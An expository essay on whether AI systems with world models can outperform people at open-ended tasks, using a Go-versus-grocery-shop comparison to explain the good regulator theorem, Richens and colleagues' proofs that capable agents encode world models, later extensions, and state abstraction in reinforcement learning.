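# Whether an AI system that models its domain can outperform people at open-ended tasks, and how much of the world it must model

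## The argument and the terms it depends on

In artificial intelligence, a world model is anything that lets a system predict the result of an action in a given situation. A chess program that can work out the board after a move has one, and so does a robot that can estimate where a pushed cup will end up. Interest in world models has grown again in recent years because developers want AI systems to work in kitchens, offices and streets, where nobody can write out all the rules in advance. Researchers have not settled whether a system with a good model of its surroundings could do that work better than people, or how much of the world the model would have to cover first.

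The idea predates AI research. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by imitating outside events. An engineer designing a bridge represents loads and girders as numbers, reasons with the numbers, and translates the result into a prediction about whether the bridge would hold a train, without sending one across. Craik argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can similarly try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. An April 2026 article in Mint dates the concept of a world model to this book. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came close to the idea earlier. According to the reference page *What are mental models?*, in 1896 he described reasoning as mental experiments on a diagram.

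The case that a machine with such a model could outperform people runs like this:

1. To act well at a task, a system has to anticipate the consequences of the actions open to it.
2. In an open domain, those consequences depend on rules that nobody has stated in full, on what other people will do, and on goals that the system has to infer.
3. Anticipating consequences of that kind takes a model of the rules, the people and the goals.
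4. A machine with a model about as good as a person's would also have a machine's speed, memory and capacity to search through alternatives.
5. So a machine with a good enough model could surpass people at tasks in open domains.

A domain here is the part of the world whose events can affect success at a task. A domain is closed if its rules, possible moves and measure of success are fixed and complete, and open if they are partly unstated and can change. An open-ended task is one in an open domain, where part of the work is to find out what counts as success.

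Step 3 allows the model to take any form. A designer may build it on purpose, or it may arise unplanned, since there are proofs that an agent competent at enough different goals must encode a model of its environment. Step 4 requires predictions "about as good" as people's but doesn't specify how close they must be. The gap matters because speed and search increase the harm from bad predictions as well as the value of good ones. A program that compares a million plans against a faulty model will tend to settle on a plan that looks good because of the fault.

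### A game and a shop

Go and a small grocery shop sit near the two ends of the range.

| | Go | A small shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid; surrounded stones come off; a page or two holds the rest | Tax and food-safety law, the lease, supplier terms, and customs such as how long a regular may leave a bill unpaid |
| Players | Two, with opposite aims | Customers, staff, suppliers, a landlord, rival shops, inspectors, thieves |
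| Goal | To control more of the board than the opponent at the end | Profit, over some period that nobody has fixed; also staff who stay, a good name in the street, and perhaps Sundays off |
| What a player can see | The whole board | The till and the shelves, but little of what customers think or rivals plan |

The left column is complete enough to play from, but anyone who has worked in a shop could add to the right one. Its contents also change, for example when a supplier goes out of business or a discount chain opens across the road. Some of what matters is out of sight. The article in Mint gives the example of fish rotting in a broken freezer at the back of a shop. A model built from video would miss both the freezer and the smell. The example is now realistic because AI agents have run real shops.

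### States, actions and policies

Zhu (2026) sets out the usual vocabulary in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. The state $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, and the action $a_t$ is what the system does in it. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$, where $e$ stands for the environment, such as a particular shop. In Go, the effect of a move on the board is certain, and only the opponent's reply is in doubt. In the shop, nobody knows the transition function. If the system cuts the price of bread by a tenth, Saturday could turn out in many different ways.

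The system often sees only part of the state, so it must rely on its history $h_t$, the record of everything it has observed and done. A policy, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, is the rule for choosing an action based on that history and the system's goal $g$. A reward function $r_g(s_t, a_t)$ scores progress towards the goal, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

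The framework handles some of the difficulties of running a shop. A system that does not know which environment it is in can work that out from past transitions, much as a new manager learns the neighbourhood. But Zhu assumes that somebody supplies the goal and the reward, and that the transition function stays the same throughout an episode. Both assumptions hold in Go. Deciding what to reward, however, is a large part of a shop manager's job, and Zhu notes in passing that designing a reward is an engineering problem in its own right. One can always include changing rules in the state, but the state must then also include whatever changes them, such as the town council.

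A system can use a world model to plan. It predicts the states that each candidate sequence of actions would lead to, scores the outcomes against the goal, and takes the first action of the best sequence. It then observes the result and plans again. A shopkeeper deciding whether to stock Christmas trees does something similar by imagining the delivery, the pavement space the trees would take up, the sales before Christmas and the trees left unsold afterwards.

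A system that learns without a model adjusts its policy directly, without imagining outcomes first. It either copies recorded decisions or learns by trial and error, repeating whatever brought reward. The result resembles a habit, such as ordering extra milk before a holiday weekend. Habits are fast, but they can stop being useful when the goal changes. If the owner decides to sell the shop and wants the shelves empty by June, a planner can use the same model and score its predictions against the new goal, while a system that has only habits must learn new ones. A system can also combine the two methods by practising inside the model and learning its policy there. The Mint article suggests this for a robotic shopkeeper, which would need far more hours of experience than it could easily collect in a real shop.

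An explicit model is a separate component that can run on its own to make predictions. An implicit model is one that a network encodes after training for something else. The boundary between the two is not sharp. Zhu points out that choosing an action given the situation, predicting the next observation given the action, and inferring which action linked two observations are all conditional distributions of a single joint distribution over actions and observations. One network can learn them together. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described training a large language model as implicitly learning a world model. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li doubts that language alone is enough to learn one.

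### What "how large" can mean

People who ask how much of the world a system must model may have any of three quantities in mind.

One measure of how much of the world a system models is the number of features it represents. A Go position consists of 361 points, each empty, black or white, plus whose turn it is and a little of the game's history. A model of a shop might include its stock and prices but leave out the freezer.

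Another is how accurate the predictions are, and how far ahead they stay accurate. Reordering bread needs a prediction for tomorrow, but signing a lease needs one for several years, and errors compound over that time. If a model predicts each day correctly 99 times in 100, and its mistakes are independent and never cancel out, it will get 100 days in a row right only about 37 times in 100.

Coverage is the share of situations in a task that a system's model predicts well enough to act on. A model fitted to ordinary weeks may predict very well in those weeks but poorly during a power cut or a street festival. Researchers call the difference between the situations in training and those the system now meets a distribution shift.

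A real device can have a lot of one of these quantities and little of another. Project Genie, which Google released in January 2026, turns a prompt into a scene that a user can walk through. It represents a lot of visual detail, but according to Mint it runs for at most 60 seconds before the simulation starts to break down. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, one of Craik's examples, was a set of pulleys on levers that added up oscillations of different frequencies. It tracked a single feature, the height of the tide, closely and at any place, but it could not account for a storm surge.

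A model can be tiny and still be good enough, because it does not have to copy everything. Zhu says that a model captures selected properties that suit its purpose. Craik says that any working model is an analogy, and so is "bound somewhere to break down". The argument depends on whether the model breaks down inside its domain. A designer can check that this does not happen in Go, but in the shop the designer would first have to know where the domain ends.

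### Open-ended tasks and open-ended systems

Researchers also use "open-ended" for a property of systems, which has surprisingly little to do with open-ended tasks. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it through an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts (aircraft designs, say, or strategies) and keeps trying to predict later ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the artifacts up to $t$. The system is novel if harder artifacts are always still to come:

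$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if a longer history always helps, so that for any $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. A television showing random noise is not novel, because an observer who has learned the distribution of the noise has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

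AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, counts as open-ended even though Go is a closed domain. Its artifacts are the successive policies it produces during training. These include moves that professionals would hardly ever play. Professionals can study those moves and improve, but later policies still beat them. By contrast, a program that runs a shop by ordering the same forty products every week, and keeps its customers happy, would be doing an open-ended task without producing anything novel. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the rules of Go make the search tractable, and that self-play of this kind cannot by itself yield science that combines distant fields. AlphaGo's open-endedness is therefore no evidence that a similar program could run the shop.

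### What counts as outperforming people

Their paper defines artificial superhuman intelligence as the ability to do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. This is the top of the scale, and systems below it can still do much useful work. A claim that a system outperforms people needs a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. For the shop, this group could be assistants in their first week, owners with twenty years' experience, or the buying team of a supermarket chain. A system that outperforms the new assistants may not outperform the buying team.

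The claim that an AI system outperforms people also needs a measure, because a system can be better on some of quality, speed, cost and reliability and worse on others. A system that sets prices as well as a shop's owner does, but in one second and at any hour, is faster and probably cheaper. If it mistakenly orders four thousand lettuces once a year, it is less reliable, and that error may put a small shop out of business. An average over many decisions can hide such an error.

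### A dispute about open-ended problems

In an exchange on the forum LessWrong, participants discussed whether the open-endedness of a task helps people stay ahead of AI. They were commenting on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post by snewman, a software engineer best known for Writely, which became Google Docs. The participants treat GPT-4, released in March 2023, as a leading model, so they were discussing systems that are now several generations old.

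The post's main claim is that a loop in which AI systems design better AI systems might level off. A commenter objected that human skill is evidently no ceiling, since AlphaGo quickly went far past the professionals. snewman agreed, but noted that computers beat people by an enormous margin at multiplying large numbers and by a smaller, though still decisive, margin at Go. snewman suggested that perhaps people get harder to outperform as problems become more complex and open-ended ("Not impossible, just harder?").

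The commenter replied that the obstacle is training data, which are much harder to create for open-ended problems than for a game with clear rules. This mostly explains snewman's pattern rather than refuting it. A Go program can play itself as often as the hardware allows, because the rules supply the transition function and the final position supplies the reward. A shop has only one December a year to learn from. If data are the obstacle, records from ten thousand shops or a faithful simulator would remove it. But the post also raises the possibility that the number of facts to keep in mind, and the subtlety of the connections between them, make it inherently harder to progress beyond the human level, and more data would not obviously help with that.

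The commenter next pointed out that machines were worse than people at folding laundry, but better placed on many problems that are far more open-ended. Everyone recognises a folded shirt, and the task has no opponent, so a task's difficulty for machines cannot depend only on how open-ended it is. The example is weaker as a reply to snewman, who was asking how far machines pull ahead once they have caught up. But it fits the explanation based on data rather well, since recordings of hands folding cloth are scarcer than games of Go.

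The commenter also said that many professionals are pretty bad at decisions involving probability. If so, the shop program only needs a better model of the street than the owner's, even if that model isn't good. Neither side offered measurements, but the commenter's claim is at least easy to check, because people and machines can forecast the same events and we can compare their forecasts with what happens.

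Others in the same thread argued about step 4. One suggested that a system exactly as good as the best human at everything, but a hundred times faster and running in a million copies with shared memories, would already count as superintelligence. snewman doubted that the speed would come early, since developers would probably use efficiency gains to make the systems more capable. Another participant asked how much of the work can happen "in a computer's head" when experiments and construction still take time. Likewise, faster thinking does not shorten the shop's wait to see whether customers come back.

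A commenter also made a rough estimate of how much a model has to hold by tallying what a physicist knows after a long career: the basic world model everyone acquires in childhood, a few hundred books, a few thousand hours of lectures, and perhaps 40,000 hours of work experience and thinking. That is a large but finite amount, and on this view an AI system could leave out much of what else a person knows. snewman worried that deep expertise in every speciality might take more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than the brain has synapses, and that a system with all that expertise would still have to select the right speciality at any given moment.

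## Proofs that a capable agent's behaviour encodes a model of its environment

The third step of the argument was that a system needs a model to anticipate consequences in an open domain. But a system could act well without anticipating anything if it had the right habit for every situation. Since 1970 several researchers have tried to prove that habits alone are enough only up to some level of competence, and that any system more competent than that must contain a model.

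### The good regulator theorem

The first attempt at such a proof came from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps some outcome steady against disturbances, as a thermostat keeps a shop's fridge cold while customers open and close the door.

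Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy, or unpredictability, of the outcome. The best regulators minimize this entropy. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the theorem is that the simplest of these best regulators follow a deterministic map from states of the system to states of the regulator, so they always respond to the same situation in the same way. Conant and Ashby called such a map a model.

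The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it excludes any regulator that is more complex than necessary, so it does not cover every good one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that the map may assign the same response to every state, which would leave it empty of content. If a fridge held its temperature steadiest by running the compressor at one speed all day, that constant speed would count as a model of the shop. Low entropy also does not guarantee success, since a fridge that stays at exactly 30 degrees has a perfectly predictable temperature but is too warm. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

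The theorem also has apparent counterexamples. Researchers in artificial life have built many simple simulated or robotic creatures that do their tasks without any evident model. Virgo and colleagues tried to keep the intuition behind the theorem while accounting for these creatures. In their version, an observer first chooses which states count as good, such as all those in which the milk is between 1 and 5 degrees. The regulator is good if it and its environment can start in a good state and never leave the good states. They proved that a regulator is good in this sense exactly when an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. The observer matches each internal state of the regulator with a set of states the environment might be in, and these sets must change with each new sensor reading as a reasoner's beliefs would.

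This theorem applies to every good regulator in a deterministic setting, including a doorstop. A doorstop has a single internal state, which an observer can interpret as a permanent belief that the door is in one of the states from which it stays open. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. Conant and Ashby had concluded that a designer should always begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice because the model their own theorem guarantees may be as trivial as the doorstop's.

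### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). Richens and colleagues summarise him as proposing that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without any explicit representation of the world. A robot does not need a stored map of the chairs in a room if it can look for a chair each time it moves. Avoiding a model has practical advantages, because models of real systems are hard to learn and a system that plans with a model is limited by the model's errors.

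Richens and colleagues think that later work has largely supported Brooks, since developers have trained agents that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit model. But these agents may have learned implicit models during training, and researchers have found signs of such models inside trained networks. So it matters whether some level of competence requires a model, explicit or implicit.

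### Bets that reveal a probability

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, under certain conditions, a capable agent's behaviour encodes a model of its environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. They also assume that the probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ never changes. A world model, in their sense, is a set of estimates $\hat{P}$ of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error.

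A goal is a state or action to bring about now, at the next step, or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, and the goal depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare its chances of success with each option, and the proof relies on such choices.

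The failure rate $\delta$ measures the agent against the best possible policy. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$,

$$P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \text{agent}) \ \geq\ (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi).$$

If the best policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition concerns only the agent's results, not how it works or was trained. The proof does assume that the agent never acts at random.

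Suppose such an agent runs the small shop. The state $s$ is closing time on a Friday with twenty loaves left, the action $a$ is to halve the price, and $s'$ is an empty bread shelf. An investigator who cannot look inside the agent wants to find $P$. She asks it *either* to wipe the counter first and then have the shelf empty on at most $k$ of the next $N$ half-price Fridays, *or* to sweep the floor first and then have it empty on more than $k$ of them. The chore doesn't affect bread sales; it only commits the agent to one of the two options. After the chore, the agent can only keep returning to $s$ and halving the price, $N$ times in all. The number of empty shelves, $X$, therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin.

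The investigator asks again with $k = 0, 1, 2$ and so on. "More than $k$" is the better bet when $k$ is small, and "at most $k$" when it is large. A perfect agent switches at the median of $X$, which is within one of $NP$, so the investigator can estimate $P$ by dividing the switching point by $N$. With $P = 0.3$ and $N = 50$, the agent switches from sweeping to wiping at $k = 15$, which gives $15/50 = 0.3$. She can repeat the procedure for every other state, action and outcome.

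An imperfect agent may pick the worse side of a bet, but only if the two sides are close in probability. It can choose "at most $k$" only when $P(X \le k) \geq (1-\delta)\,P(X > k)$, and the same condition with the two sides swapped applies to "more than $k$". In the bread example, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must still switch at exactly 15. With $\delta = 0.3$ it could switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the investigator would estimate $P$ to be between 0.28 and 0.32.

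### How accurate the model has to be

Theorem 1 gives a limit that holds for every such agent, at any depth $n$ above 1 and any failure rate below 1:

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \ \leq\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof in the appendix begins with the switching point, $k^*$. The two conditions on the agent's choices imply that $P(X \le k^*)$ and $P(X \ge k^*)$ are each at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits how far a quantity can stray from its mean with a given probability. Here it gives $|k^* - NP| \leq \sqrt{NP(1-P)/(1-\delta)}$, and dividing by $N$ bounds the error in the estimate of $P$. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening chore adds one, so $N$ attempts need a goal of depth $n = 2N+1$. Substituting $N = (n-1)/2$ gives the theorem.

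Richens and colleagues also state a faster rate. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error scales as $O(\delta/\sqrt{n}) + O(1/n)$. The two results are consistent because they come from the same bets through different inequalities. Chebyshev's inequality holds for a distribution of any shape, so it is loose. Even for a perfect agent, it gives an error bound that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, although the agent's switching point reveals the median almost exactly. The faster rate relies on the binomial distribution being approximately normal when $NP(1-P)$ is large. Near the middle of the normal curve, a small failure rate can move the switching point only a small distance, proportional to $\delta$.

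The difference appears only at great depth. With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the general bound and the appendix's approximate formula are nearly equal at $n = 101$, but at $n = 10{,}001$ the bound is about 0.0075 and the formula gives about 0.001.

The general bound works out as follows for some other cases.

| $P$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Depth $n$ | Attempts $N$ | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
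| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 50 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 901 | 450 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 50 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,001 | 500 | 0.005 |

At depth 11, the agent's model may put an even chance anywhere from about a quarter to about three quarters. At depth 101, its estimate must be within about 7 percentage points. The rows for $\delta = 0.9$ are more surprising, because an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best policy must still encode an accurate model if it does that well on sufficiently deep goals.

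For rare events, the permitted error can be larger than $P$ itself, as it is when $P = 0.01$ and $n = 101$. An agent really could take such an event to be impossible and still do as well as a perfect one. In 50 attempts, an event with a chance of 1 in 100 never happens about 60 per cent of the time, so "at most $k$" is the better bet for every $k$, including zero, and the agent would choose it every time. With $\delta = 0.1$, bets of this kind first reveal the mistake at 75 attempts, or depth 151. Other goals might reveal it sooner, for instance if the rare event were the only way into some state. But an agent can be very competent without knowing about a one-in-a-hundred event, even one that could ruin a shop.

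### Agents that seek only immediate results

The bound permits any error when $n = 1$. This could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues examined the case separately. They proved (Theorem 2) that if an agent is optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next step, no procedure can extract any information about the transition probabilities from its choices.

To pick the best next step, an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The proof uses the extreme case of a world in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot rule that world out or learn anything about its probabilities.

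Brooks is therefore right about robots that only ever have to make the best next move, which could manage with habits alone. An agent needs a model when a task has several steps and it has to weigh one sequence against another. In the shop, habits could be enough for handing over the right change, but getting through the winter without running out of cash requires a model.

### An experiment on small random worlds

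Richens and colleagues also tested whether they could extract a model in practice. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any given state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. The extraction procedure had access only to the agents' choices. It used simpler bets than those in the proof, comparing a run of successes with a run of failures.

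For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.044 at depth 20 and 0.034 at depth 50. It levelled off at 0.031 from depth 200 onwards. For agents with only 500 steps, the error was 0.171 at depth 10 and never fell below 0.155, even at depth 600.

These floors probably come from errors in what the agents themselves had learned. Deeper goals revealed an agent's knowledge more precisely but could not correct those errors. If 10,000 random steps are spread evenly over the 100 state-action combinations, an agent sees each one about 100 times. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 is typically off by about 0.03 after 100 observations and by about 0.14 after 5.

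Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst failure rate was 1, and Theorem 1 guarantees nothing in that case. The extraction still worked, and the error in the extracted model fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as in the theorem, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04.

However, each of these agents built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover such a model from behaviour even when the theorem's conditions fail. It does not test whether an agent trained without a model ends up with one, which is what Brooks and his critics disagree about.

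### When the environment changes

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that faces new goals in an unchanging environment. Richens and Everitt had already studied changing environments in 2024. According to Richens and colleagues, that work showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

This is strictly more than the transition function. Suppose that whenever the shop is busy, the pavement outside is crowded. Passers-by may be wandering in, or the shop's queue may be spilling onto the street. The transition function can be identical in both cases, because it gives only the probability of each complete next state, shop and pavement together. An agent that knows the transition function can plan for any goal. But if the council narrows the pavement, trade will fall only in the first case, so the agent has to know which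 case it is in. Dealing with a changed street therefore takes more knowledge than dealing with a new instruction from the owner.

Nayebi (2026) proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that transition probabilities also do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the bread sells out on 80 per cent of half-price Fridays and 50 per cent of full-price ones. After a half-price Friday when it sells out, the owner asks whether it would have sold out at full price. The two percentages are compatible with any probability from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent. So even with an exact transition function, a manager could not work out how much of a past success was due to the decision.

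### Random choices and hidden states

Two extensions of the 2025 theorem appeared early in 2026. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, as many trained systems do. The theorem still holds if the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet wins at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices reveal nothing about its environment. Random choice weakens the result even below that limit. With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 50 attempts, the permitted error rises from 0.07 to about 0.12.

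Cifuentes also simplified the goals. A bet on "at most $k$ of $N$" is a list of every order in which the successes and failures could come, and that list grows exponentially with $N$. He replaced this with a choice between two alternatives, such as three successes in a row or ten failures in a row. For agents that don't choose at random, these bets determine the probabilities with an error that shrinks as $\log n/n$. An agent's behaviour can therefore encode a model even if the agent is much less general than the original theorem assumes.

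He then extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state. He acknowledges that the result is odd, since it holds even if all states look identical to the agent. The goals are still stated in terms of the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. Because there is no deadline, moving at random after the first move is also an optimal way to complete the attempts. In the shop, the agent would bet on how often the fish goes off in a freezer it cannot inspect, and someone else would check the fish to settle the bet. The conclusion no longer follows if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, because an agent to which everything looks the same could then be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

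Nayebi's treatment of hidden states is more useful for a shop. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so he asked what an agent must be able to predict about its own future observations instead of trying to recover the mechanism. In each of his tests, the agent bets on whether a given event will happen after a fixed series of actions. For example, the actions could be halving the price on Friday and Saturday, and the event could be taking more than £500 on both days.

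He proved that an agent with a low average failure rate must usually choose the right side of bets with a clear favourite. Suppose its average failure rate is 0.05, and half the bets have a favourite with at least a 75 per cent chance. Then it chooses the wrong side of those bets at most 15 per cent of the time. An investigator cannot use bets at even odds to tell a 60 per cent chance from a 90 per cent one, but can estimate the probability by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. With ten different lotteries and an average failure rate of 1 per cent, the typical error in the estimate is at most 0.15.

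A related theorem concerns memory. The shop might look exactly the same on two Monday mornings, even though the dairy rang on the Friday before one of them to warn of a strike. If the right bet about tomorrow's milk is a confident yes on one Monday and a confident no on the other, an agent whose memory is the same on both must lose at least one bet. Agents that do well on such bets must therefore remember whatever makes the right answers differ.

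All these results of Nayebi's require only a low failure rate on average. That is a much more realistic condition than a limit on the worst failure, but it weakens the conclusion about coverage. For environments that the agent sees in full, his limit on the average error is a sum of several terms. Most of them vanish as the number of attempts grows, but one does not:

$$\bar\delta \cdot \frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}$$

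Here $\bar\delta$ is the average failure rate, and $\gamma$, which one can set anywhere between 0 and ½, is how far a bet's probability must be from ½ before the proof treats the bet as having a clear answer. Since $\gamma$ is below ½, the fraction is always above 1, so with an average failure rate of 0.1, the average error could be 0.1 or more at any depth. For example, an agent could know nine tenths of the transitions perfectly and be completely wrong about the rest.

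### What carries over to an open domain

The shop used as an example so far breaks most of the theorems' conditions. The 2026 extensions deal with hidden states and random choices, so change is now a bigger difficulty. The theorems of Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes and Nayebi all assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed. Nayebi comes closest to relaxing this assumption, with a result about regimes, such as a tourist season and a winter season. If the right bet differs between the two regimes, a competent agent must keep track of which one it is in. But the agent has to be tested on those regimes, and Nayebi says explicitly that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The work by Richens and Everitt has a similar limit. It describes what an agent must know if it adapts to a large set of shifts, but gives no reason to expect that an agent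 that coped with earlier changes will cope with a discount chain opening across the road.

The proofs also require that the agent can return to any state. A shop that has gone bankrupt cannot go back and try another price. A solvent shop would need most of a year to run fifty half-price Fridays, and conditions on its street will have changed by then. The proofs also use goals without deadlines, and Cifuentes warns that his result for hidden states might be false if slowness were penalised.

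Like Zhu's framework, the theorems take the goal as given, in their case as a precise formula over states and actions. None of them bears on how an agent would work out what the owner wants.

Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The investigator extracted the probabilities by offering the agent a long series of artificial bets, and the agent itself may have no component it could run to compare plans. This matters for the fourth step of the argument, because a machine's speed and capacity for search are worth much more if it can run its model. The result is also compatible with Brooks's objection to explicit representation. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, but an agent with no separate model in its design could satisfy their theorem.

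The theorems set a standard that people may not meet either. The failure rate compares an agent with the best possible policy on every goal up to a given depth. A system that runs a shop only has to beat the shop's owner at the goals that come up there. It could do so while failing completely at other goals, and then Theorem 1 would place no limit on the errors in its model. How much its model could leave out depends on which features matter to its task.

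Richens and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion about an agent meant to handle any goal. Training it must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its domain, so nobody can guarantee its performance on long tasks where learning such a model is infeasible. They expect that an agent in such a domain will have to learn partly on the job. In a shop, it can do that no faster than customers arrive.

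## Theory of how much of the world a model must cover

An agent that must handle any goal has to learn an accurate model of its whole environment, but an agent with a short list of goals can leave a lot out. A shop manager, for example, may only need to sell the bread, pay the rent on time and keep the staff. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn to act from rewards, have worked out how much an agent with limited goals can leave out and what it loses by doing so. Some of them also argue that the world is too big for any agent to model well, so an agent should never stop learning.

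### State abstraction

Suppose the manager describes the shop each morning by answering 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is raining, whether the schools are on holiday and whether the awning needs cleaning. The answers can combine in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ ways, and each combination is a state. If only six of the answers affect how much bread to order, the manager can drop the other 14 questions and work with $2^6 = 64$ states.

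The model shrinks even more than the list of states, because it includes a probability of moving from each state to every other under each action. With five actions, a full table contains $64 \times 63 \times 5 = 20{,}160$ independent numbers for 64 states and about 5.5 trillion for 1,048,576 states. A shop that logged one transition a minute would take about ten million years to log 5.5 trillion transitions.

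*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a function $\phi$ that maps each true state to an abstract one. In the shop, $\phi$ deletes the 14 answers. Deciding what to delete is hard, and there is more than one reasonable standard. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the existing methods into five types, according to what two states must share before a system treats them as one. Their paper *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* summarises what each type preserves. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The value of an action is the total reward to expect from taking it and then following some policy. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that estimates these values without a model.

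| What two states must share | Does planning find the best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but its estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

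A system can go wrong even when it keeps everything that determines the best action. Suppose a system runs a shop, and its best action at nine in the morning is to open the door, whether the shop has £10,000 in the bank or £50. If the system merges those two states, it can no longer represent the difference between them, so when it later chooses whether to spend £9,950 on a sign, it can't account for the fall in the bank balance.

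Walsh and colleagues illustrate the other standards with a small grid world whose state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. Two of the actions change only the colour or the counter, and both lose points. The penalty for changing the colour is larger when the colour's number is higher. A system that needs the value of every action must therefore track the colour, if only to calculate the penalty for a useless action. A system that needs only the best action and its value can drop the colour and the counter and keep the position. Of the five standards, this is the least demanding one that still guarantees optimal planning. A system that keeps only what determines the best action retains just the horizontal position, and it plans badly.

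These standards require states to match exactly, and no two mornings in a real shop do. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) extends two of the five types to states that are only nearly alike. The rewards and transitions of an abstract state are then weighted averages over the true states inside it, so the model may be slightly wrong about every one of them. What happens next can also depend on which true state the shop is in, which the model no longer records.

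### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, approach the problem from the model's intended use. A planner uses its model to work out how good a policy is. It starts with a function $v$ that gives every state a provisional value, then revises the value of each state $s$ by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

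Here $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ chooses, $S'$ is the next state according to the model, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ is called a Bellman operator, and applying it repeatedly produces the policy's true value.

Let $\Pi$ be the policies that the planner will consider and $\mathcal{V}$ the value functions that it will use. Write $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ for the operator that uses a rival model $\tilde m$ in place of $m$. The two models count as value equivalent exactly when they produce the same update for every one of those policies and functions:

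$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \qquad (\pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal{V}).$$

For that planner the two models are interchangeable, however much they disagree about everything else.

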